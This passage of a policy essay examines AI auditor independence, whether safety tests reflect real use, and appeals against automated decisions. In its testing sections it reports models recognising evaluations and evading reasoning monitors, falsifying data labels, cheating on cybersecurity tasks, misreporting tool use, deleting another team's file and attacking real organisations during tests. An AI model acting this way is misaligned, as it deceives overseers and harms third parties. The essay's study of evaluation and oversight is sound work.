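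Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies, but state auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

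This evidence shows that choosing auditors well is not enough if companies can decide that they need no audit, but it does not show that the bias auditors wrote false reports. Similarly, roughly 30% of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit in a given year under either set of rules. The Comptroller's review also gives reason to doubt that public money guarantees good work, because the city's officials did not depend on employers for their pay and still missed most of what the state auditors found.

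The EU's Digital Services Act makes audits harder to avoid. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The platform still chooses the auditor, although the act bans fees that depend on the result and limits the other work an auditor may do for the platform. The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered services such as social networks, online shops and search engines. They show that a law can get large companies to commission and publish audits, but not whether an auditor chosen by someone else would have reached the same conclusions.

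### Who else could pay, and who could choose

Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropists and AI companies now fund most assessments. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence from any industry about how well the alternatives work. In January 2026 they called for progress on them by the end of the year.

| Who pays | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
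| The audited company | It has the money and already needs the report | It can reward a lenient auditor with more work |
| Philanthropists | The auditor needs no fee from the company | Donors may stop giving, and the company still controls access |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little interest in harms that lead to no claim |
| A fund run by a regulator | The company can't withhold the fee | Politicians may put pressure on the regulator |
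| A levy on the industry | Even a small one could pay for many audits | Large companies may try to control the fund |
| Business customers in sensitive fields | They rely on the result | Each may wait for another customer to pay |

An insurer would care a great deal about a cyberattack that could cost it millions, but it would have little reason to pay for a count of missing hospital letters unless refused applicants could win compensation.

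Changing who pays does little if the company still chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pay them from fees charged to companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat reform.

The main weakness is that joining is voluntary. A company that expected a bad report could stay out, as it can under California's SB 813, unless customers, insurers or a law made it join. The clearinghouse would also need public staff to match auditors with audits, and companies would have to reveal their secrets to auditors they had not chosen. The Federation prefers private auditors under public oversight partly because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But a clearinghouse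 under direct government oversight could face the same political pressure.

### Rules for auditors and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a ban on fees that depend on the findings, and both Illinois and SB 813 include one. It stops a company from paying extra for a favourable report, but the auditor may still want to please the company to win another contract. Legislators should word the ban carefully, because a ban on all variable pay would also rule out Gujarat's bonus, which depended on results but rewarded accuracy rather than a favourable answer.

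Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent auditors in a field that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra certificates in specialities such as biosecurity. This would take time and would at first reduce the supply of auditors. Gujarat's auditors also had certificates, so accreditation can show that auditors are able to do the work but not that they will report what they find.

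To deal with that, Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. An AI version would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might also have a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access, the remedy that Gujarat's experience most clearly supports. Such a body would probably need legislation, and it would have to pay more than government salaries to attract experts from a rich industry. The companies or the audit firms could also gain too much influence over it, so Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both.

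Limits on personal and financial ties are harder to apply in such a small field, where many experts hold shares in AI companies or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit, and impose a cooling-off period on people who move between companies and auditors. If a long period would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work on audits led by someone else.

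Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would have to find other clients, or the rule would have to be looser for AI.

A right to publish matters most when the auditor finds something serious. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for full editorial control and for evaluators with no other significant business with AI companies. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. This last request is valuable because it would make a lenient evaluator easier to spot. But admitting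 more evaluators gives more people access to secrets, and their reports could help attackers, so companies keep a right to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not use this right merely to hide an unfavourable finding, but Edwards still expects commercial and political motives to influence redactions.

Most of these remedies need more auditors than there are now. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside assessment of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50, and in October METR committed six people to Anthropic alone. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the system, which would make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and graduate students to do some of the work. Auditing the housing office's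 tool takes less specialised skill, and an experienced housing officer may be more useful there than an expert on neural networks.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test AI auditors much as Duflo and colleagues tested pollution auditors. Two teams would audit the same snapshot of a model, with the same scope, criteria and access. The company would choose and pay one team, while a fund would pay the other and assign it at random. Neither would see the other's findings. If the company's team were regularly milder, that would be direct evidence that auditors are more lenient when the company chooses and pays them. Honest teams sometimes disagree, so the researchers would also need pairs in which the fund paid both teams, to measure how much disagreement is normal.

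Hidden faults would make the results easier to interpret. Engineers could take a copy of the housing office's tool and make its document search skip scanned letters, then see which auditors reported the problem. Suppose that company-paid teams reported such faults 60% of the time and assigned teams 80%. With one fault per audit, an 80% chance of detecting that difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the trial would need about

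(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 80

audits in each group. There are too few frontier developers for that. Even if there were enough, 160 audits at the lowest assurance level would cost between $48 million and $96 million, at the prices that Brundage and colleagues estimate. A trial on applications such as housing tools, hospital summaries and customer-service agents would be far more practical, although its results might not hold for audits of developers.

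California may soon have reason to pay for such a trial. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reports that Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading developers and set standards for an adequate audit.

In a trial, the researchers should not tell the company's auditors which audits a second team will repeat. In Gujarat, auditors working under the old rules seem to have become more accurate after an unexpected recheck at one of their plants, and that reaction would hide the difference the researchers wanted to measure. Outside a trial, it is a good reason for a regulator to announce that it will repeat some audits, without saying which.

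## Whether test results describe the system people use

Even an independent auditor can report a misleading figure. A test measures what a model does with prompts somebody chose, but a regulator or a housing office wants to know what the system does with the prompts it receives. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests cannot support the safety claims governments now ask for, while supporters of testing think better tests can close most of the gap. The two sides are partly arguing about different problems, because a test can mislead when its prompts don't resemble real use, when the model recognises the test and behaves differently, or when the scorer marks answers wrongly.

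### Test prompts and real prompts

Companies publish many safety scores that are not meant to estimate how often a deployed system fails. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it on difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and without the filters that protect users of the live service. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Testing on hard cases is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it cannot establish how often the model will misbehave in use.

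In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a different method at OpenAI. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed details that could identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased new model then wrote the next reply. A judge model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies it flagged served as a forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

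The simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common when a new model came out, and the simulation predicted the direction of these changes 84% of the time. For forbidden content, the only kind the existing test covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing test 54%, where a coin toss would get 50%. So a common type of safety test gave almost no information about whether real users would see more of a problem or less.

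The simulation did less well at predicting actual rates, although its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real figure. One of the three hypotheses the researchers registered in advance was that the simulation would beat the naive guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The data did not support this. The simulation did beat the naive guess for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed substantially, which is when a forecast is most useful. The researchers work for OpenAI and updated their software after GPT-5.4 came out, but they fixed their main predictions before looking at the results, and they reported the hypothesis that failed.

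Their largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The main cause was a difference between the software in which the researchers ran the model and the live service, rather than old prompts. Without that difference, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. This strongly supports testing the whole application. The housing office could make the same sort of mistake if it tested its model on clean typed files while the live tool received scans.

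Even a correct forecast can go out of date. The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and in what people asked may explain some of this variation.

The study also excluded business accounts, software that reaches the model through the API, and conversations with attached files, so it left out the kind of use that matters to the housing office. But the office could copy the method by running last month's files through both the current prompt and the new one, then comparing the summaries before adopting the new prompt.

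Outside testers rarely have such records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents public data as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions. Such data are good enough for a rough comparison, but too imprecise for deciding whether a company has crossed a legal limit. An auditor with confidential access should ask for a sample of recent traffic.

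### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave well only in the test. This ability was already visible in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 told researchers that it would "prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

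| Measure | In ordinary tests | In real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning states that it is in a test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it | 62–76% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The first row shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked, while the other two show how often it raised the subject itself.

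Newer models mention more often that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found written signs that the model was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level, the figure was 50.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. Recent models have also become better at evading monitors that read their reasoning, so the written signs may increasingly understate how much the models notice.

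#### The effect on behaviour

It is much less clear how far awareness of being tested changes what a model does. OpenAI has acknowledged that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. When Apollo tested Astra in a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because it had only three days for testing and had found a great deal of awareness.

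Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out its use more explicitly. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but the institute does not yet know how far this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the exercise is weak evidence about what it would do to a real company. But other developers' models have wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before attacking them. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness just by assuming that a model's real behaviour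 is somewhat worse.

#### Tests made from real conversations

Supporters of testing reply that tests made from real use are hard for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues have good evidence for this in ordinary chat. When GPT-5.2 continued real conversations, all three measures of awareness were within 2.6 times their rates in real use, whereas handwritten alignment tests often produced rates hundreds of times higher.

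The evidence is weaker for agents, because a test has to imitate the files, websites and programs they use. Williams and colleagues had another LLM simulate these tools' responses. When that LLM had only the conversation, a judge shown a real and a simulated version mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. Giving the LLM access to the original records, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

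OpenAI later used the method on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, and the simulation was slightly less convincing, with a score of 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, and the reasoning in the original records in 0.76%. Several models produced the original records, so some of the difference may come from Astra's habits rather than flaws in the simulation. OpenAI also found that models reasoned about grading or monitoring at almost identical rates in real use and in the simulation.

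The same exercise partly tests whether awareness explains Astra's better behaviour. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed written signs of awareness. The awareness found in Astra's writing therefore does not seem to account for the improvement, though awareness that left no written signs still could.

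A housing office needs test files that look ordinary. It could take closed cases, change the names, add a hospital letter to some and send them through the same queue as new applications. A summarising tool has less opportunity than an autonomous agent to do harm by behaving differently in a test, but a model that recognises an invented file might still read it more carefully than a real one.

### Scorers that make mistakes

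Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, so their study provides little evidence about scoring errors. If the judge missed half of all deceptive replies both times, the forecast and the measured rate would agree closely, but both would be half the true figure. OpenAI had checked its judges in earlier work, but the study's rates are still based on what the judge flagged.

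Simple automatic scorers can be badly wrong too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online, so the rate of passes without cheating was 26.1%. One model's score was about five times what it should have been. Earlier audits had found much less cheating. One by NIST, the American standards agency, found it in 0.3% of records, though that figure counted all attempts and not only passes. In this case the errors inflated the scores, and a buyer who relied on them would have overestimated what the models could do.

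There is little evidence on which criteria judge models handle well. In Dussert's trial, the best small judge was right 69.1% of the time overall, and no judge was best on every criterion. But each judge answered only about forty questions per criterion, drawn from around ten cases. With so few questions, a judge that scored 70% on a criterion could have a true rate anywhere from 56% to 84%, and the real uncertainty is larger because answers about the same case are related. The results are a good reason to check a judge separately on each criterion, but they can't establish that judges are better at, for example, privacy than accessibility.

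The choice of judge also affects test results. Dussert cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which LLM judges favoured job applications written by models from their own family, regardless of quality. The experiment used 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, and the bias ranged from 67% to 82%. Dussert also cites Verga and colleagues, who found that a panel of smaller judges from different families matched human judgements better than one large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost. An office whose tool runs on an OpenAI model would therefore do better to choose judges from other developers.

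Some questions are also easier to score than others. A summary either mentions the hospital letter or doesn't, so an officer who disagrees with the judge can settle the matter in a minute by opening the file. Deciding whether a reply was deceptive may depend on the model's reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge in the WildChat trial, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although this difference could be due to chance.

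### Where repeated testing happens

The largest public effort of this kind is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's staff write the tests, run them on new models as they come out and publish every result. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

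*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, and each variant runs five times. The 20 models tested cheated at very different rates. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

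| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models in the table may be due to chance. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in documents and web pages.

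Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. The tracker is still valuable, because most public safety data comes from the developers. But its scenarios are invented, so the percentages don't measure how often models cheat in real offices. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest score, also shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, so the published score can't show how much of its good behaviour would continue in real work.

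#### Duties and regulators' trials

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. Article 9 makes risk management a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written plan. The main high-risk rules start in December 2027.

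These duties could produce the evidence that pre-release tests lack, but the act sets no sample size and no acceptable failure rate. A provider could read a hundred real summaries a week, or count complaints and crashes. A housing applicant who never learns that a letter went missing will not complain, so that count would miss her case.

Regulators have also begun trials. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs AI Airlock, whose first round included a Philips tool that uses generative AI to draft the conclusions of radiology reports. This task is similar to summarising a housing file because in both the tool may leave out something important. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority started AI Live Testing in 2025 to help firms try AI in live markets. Both schemes are voluntary, so they are a way to learn how to test rather than a continuing check on every product.

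#### Harm from the tests themselves

More realistic tests can be more dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The next month, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) also describes agents taking unauthorised actions online in a British evaluation.

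Testers of agents therefore need to isolate the test from real systems. The institute did this in its exercises with GPT-6 Astra, where other LLMs simulated every tool and Astra could not reach any real network. But Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation, which made the results harder to interpret. As a possible compromise, Williams and colleagues let the LLM that simulates the tools look things up in real services without changing them, so that its responses are more accurate. The agent being tested sees only those simulated responses. A housing office testing a summarising tool has the simpler job of making sure the tool can't send letters or change the case database during the test.

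### Predictions that others can check

The dispute would be easier to settle if developers published forecasts before release and someone else checked them afterwards. For example, a developer might predict in a system card that a model will deceive users about its tools in 5 to 15 of every 100,000 conversations. OpenAI already repeats its measurements on real traffic after a release. An outside auditor could hold the forecast, draw the later sample and have people read some of the conversations that the automated judge passed as well as those it flagged. This human review would show whether the judge missed the same failures before and after release.

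If forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low, mismatched prompts or software would be a likely explanation for the errors. If models regularly behaved worse in use than in tests, and the gap was widest for the models that most often recognised tests, critics would have much stronger evidence that awareness of being tested distorts the results.

Public incident reports can't yet show whether test results describe the system people use. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An LLM sorted them by type and severity, and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks the agents carried out without trouble. A rise in reports could mean that agents have become worse, that more people use them, or that users have become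 more willing to complain. Calculating rates from such counts would require developers and deployers to disclose how much people use each system.

Before introducing a new version of its tool, the housing office could record how many summaries it expects to leave out medical evidence, then compare the forecast with what officers find in a random sample of real files over the next three months. If the forecasts proved accurate over several versions, the council would have good reason to rely on its tests for that fault. This approach would not work for very rare disasters. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so a forecast of zero would look correct until the failure occurred.

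## Whether appeals reach the people who are harmed

The housing office can check a sample of real files to estimate how many summaries leave out medical evidence, but this won't help the claimant unless her file is in the sample. Supporters of contestability expect people like her to ask for reviews that will correct errors and expose faults nobody was looking for. Critics reply that few people appeal, that the effort falls on those least able to make it, and that reviewers may defer to the machine. Insurers and dispute bodies publish good figures on how often appeals succeed, but much less about who never appeals.

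### How many people appeal, and how many win

The most detailed figures come from Medicare Advantage, a program in which private insurers provide the US government's health coverage for older and some disabled people. Patients need the insurer's approval in advance for many treatments. Insurers use both staff and software to make these decisions, and the figures don't separate the two, so they are evidence about appeals and not about LLMs.

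Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

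KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower reversal rate for 2025, 67%. But it covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the two figures don't show that appeals have become less successful. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

The averages don't show the large differences between types of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives these figures for patients leaving hospital.

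| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The figures come from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), who audits the department's programmes. In the nursing-facility cases, from June 2024, one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all requests. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals when patients appealed. This is good evidence that appeals can expose a pattern no single patient could have seen, though someone still had to collect the results. The inspector general wants the government to gather data on each request, including which contractor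 handled it, but it doesn't yet do so routinely.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people take disputes with online platforms to independent bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the largest source of recent figures, covers the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes about services such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and about half were eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could examine the content. Many platform decisions are automated, but the figures don't show how many involve LLMs.

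The centre could review the content in only 28% of its decisions, and it reversed the platform in 59% of those. In the other 72%, the platform did not supply the content and the centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as reversals raises the rate to 88%. A default win may be worth little to the user, since the centre's decisions don't bind platforms and it often doesn't learn whether they complied. More than 5,000 people brought eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but by the end of March the centre had received the content in fewer than 150 of those cases.

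Platforms vary widely in how often they comply with decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from another dispute settlement body, User Rights. Content ended up as its decisions required close to 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta. Two of the paper's five writers work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells content-moderation software and advice, so both organisations have an interest in platforms cooperating more. Even so, the gap between two companies under the same law shows how much the effect of a non-binding decision depends on the losing platform's willingness to comply.

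#### The people who don't appeal

KFF's totals cover whole insurance contracts, so they can't show whether poorer or sicker patients appeal less often. The burden appears to be uneven. The inspector general found that insurers refused skilled nursing care to 40% of nursing-home residents who asked for it, compared with 11% of other patients. Those residents would have to appeal while in poor health. In Medicare Advantage a doctor can appeal for the patient, but a housing applicant may have nobody to do it for her.

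People seem more likely to appeal when appealing is easy. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports, from European Commission figures, that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the free internal complaint systems that platforms must run. Platforms reversed about 30% of those decisions. The outside bodies, which take more effort to use, handle a tiny fraction as many cases.

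The law can also spare people from having to appeal a second time. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% and 43% in two other American insurance markets that have no automatic outside review. The inspector general has suggested that insurers examine their own refusals more carefully when they expect outside review, though the markets also differ in other ways.

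### What a high reversal rate doesn't show

An 80% reversal rate covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so it doesn't prove that insurers get 80% of all refusals wrong. Patients' lawyers made a similar inference in a class action against UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth. They alleged that its tool for predicting how long a patient needs care, which is not an LLM, had an error rate above 90%, on the grounds that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed.

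The success rate of appeals doesn't show how often insurers are wrong overall, because people choose which refusals to appeal. A patient with a strong case, clear records and a persistent doctor is more likely to try. In 2024, patients appealed about 470,000 refusals and won about 380,000 of those appeals, but another 3.6 million refusals went uncontested. These figures are consistent with insurers being wrong in anywhere from about 9% of all refusals, if every uncontested refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

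A reversal on appeal doesn't always prove that the insurer's first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal, in which case the denial was reasonable on the earlier evidence. KFF adds that an insurer may reverse a denial to avoid independent review, because losing at that stage lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals can deny many requests and reverse the denial whenever someone appeals.

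The only way to learn about the majority who never appeal is to check some of their cases. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It drew a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts examined every file, and doctors read the medical records in some.

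Reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules, far below the reversal rate on appeal, which was above 80% in the same year. But within three months, insurers had reversed only about one in four of these wrongful refusals, or 3% of the sample, so about 10% of all refusals were wrong and still in force. Every wrongly refused patient in the sample who appealed got the treatment.

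Both sides can therefore cite the same study, because appeals worked for the people who made them, but most people who needed an appeal did not benefit from one.

Better Medicare Alliance's *A Deeper Dive on Prior Authorization in Medicare Advantage*, a reply from an industry group, objects that the inspector general relied on a "narrow sample" of 33 refusals, a tiny fraction of all Medicare Advantage members. The 33 appear to be the wrongful refusals among the 250. A random sample's precision depends on its own size and very little on the population's, and a simple random sample of 250 would put the true rate of wrongful refusals between about 9% and 17%. The objection is stronger against the 3%, which is based on a handful of cases, so "one in four" is a rough estimate. The sampled refusals also date from 2019 and depended on medical rules, so the study's percentages are not a sound basis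 for estimates about housing.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine or follow it

An appeal also fails if the reviewer trusts the tool that made the mistake. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers, who do similar work to the housing officer, from Los Angeles charities. They answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps, a federal benefit. A randomly chosen group answered alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

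Caseworkers who answered alone got 49% of the questions right. Those given chatbot suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate got 76% right, and those given suggestions that were 53% to 73% accurate got 57%. But on the questions caseworkers found easiest alone, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds, and most of those misled would have answered correctly without it.

Caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, those who saw only correct suggestions still got just 65% right, so people don't simply follow whatever the machine recommends. Because the caseworkers couldn't tell which suggestions were correct, they followed too many wrong ones and too few right ones.

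In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found stronger deference in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview from invented CVs. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates equally often. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

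The CVs were deliberately similar in quality, however, so participants lost little by following the AI. Following it when the options are about equal is different from following it when a hospital letter contradicts it. The study is better evidence about biased shortlists than about reviews in which one side presents new facts.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar but older experiment with doctors by Dratsch and colleagues, which did not involve an LLM. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. This gives some support to the English practice of using a senior reviewer, but seniority did not prevent a large drop in accuracy.

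A warning can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors judged six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of them contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). A housing office could try the same warning, but if the other models also missed the letter, the reviewer would see a reassuring green light.

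There is some contrary evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by doctors who had not. The researchers could not tell the two sets apart, and took this as evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. The similarity is reassuring about copying, but it could also mean that the doctors paid the report little attention, and it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong report.

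Participants in these experiments made a first decision and nobody argued with them, so the experiments did not test appeals. In an appeal, the reviewer hears from an applicant who has a reason to think the first decision was wrong and can point to the evidence. The high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage show that reviewers will overturn decisions in such cases, although those reviewers may not have been judging a machine's advice.

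The risk is greatest for an applicant who knows that the refusal is wrong but not why, because a reviewer who starts from the summary may find nothing to support her appeal. The experiments suggest an easy precaution: having the reviewer read the original file and write down a provisional view before seeing the summary or recommendation.

### What people have won so far

Few rulings concern LLMs, and the chatbot in the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (decided in February 2024), may not have been one. A passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and it told him he could claim the reduction after booking. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what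 the chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The passenger's conversation with the airline's chatbot took place in November 2022, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The passenger still won, because he had kept a screenshot and did not need to explain the technology. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it is a useful example of a deployer being held responsible for its system. It also shows how favourable the circumstances have to be for a challenge to succeed, since most people harmed by a summary they never saw have no such record to submit.

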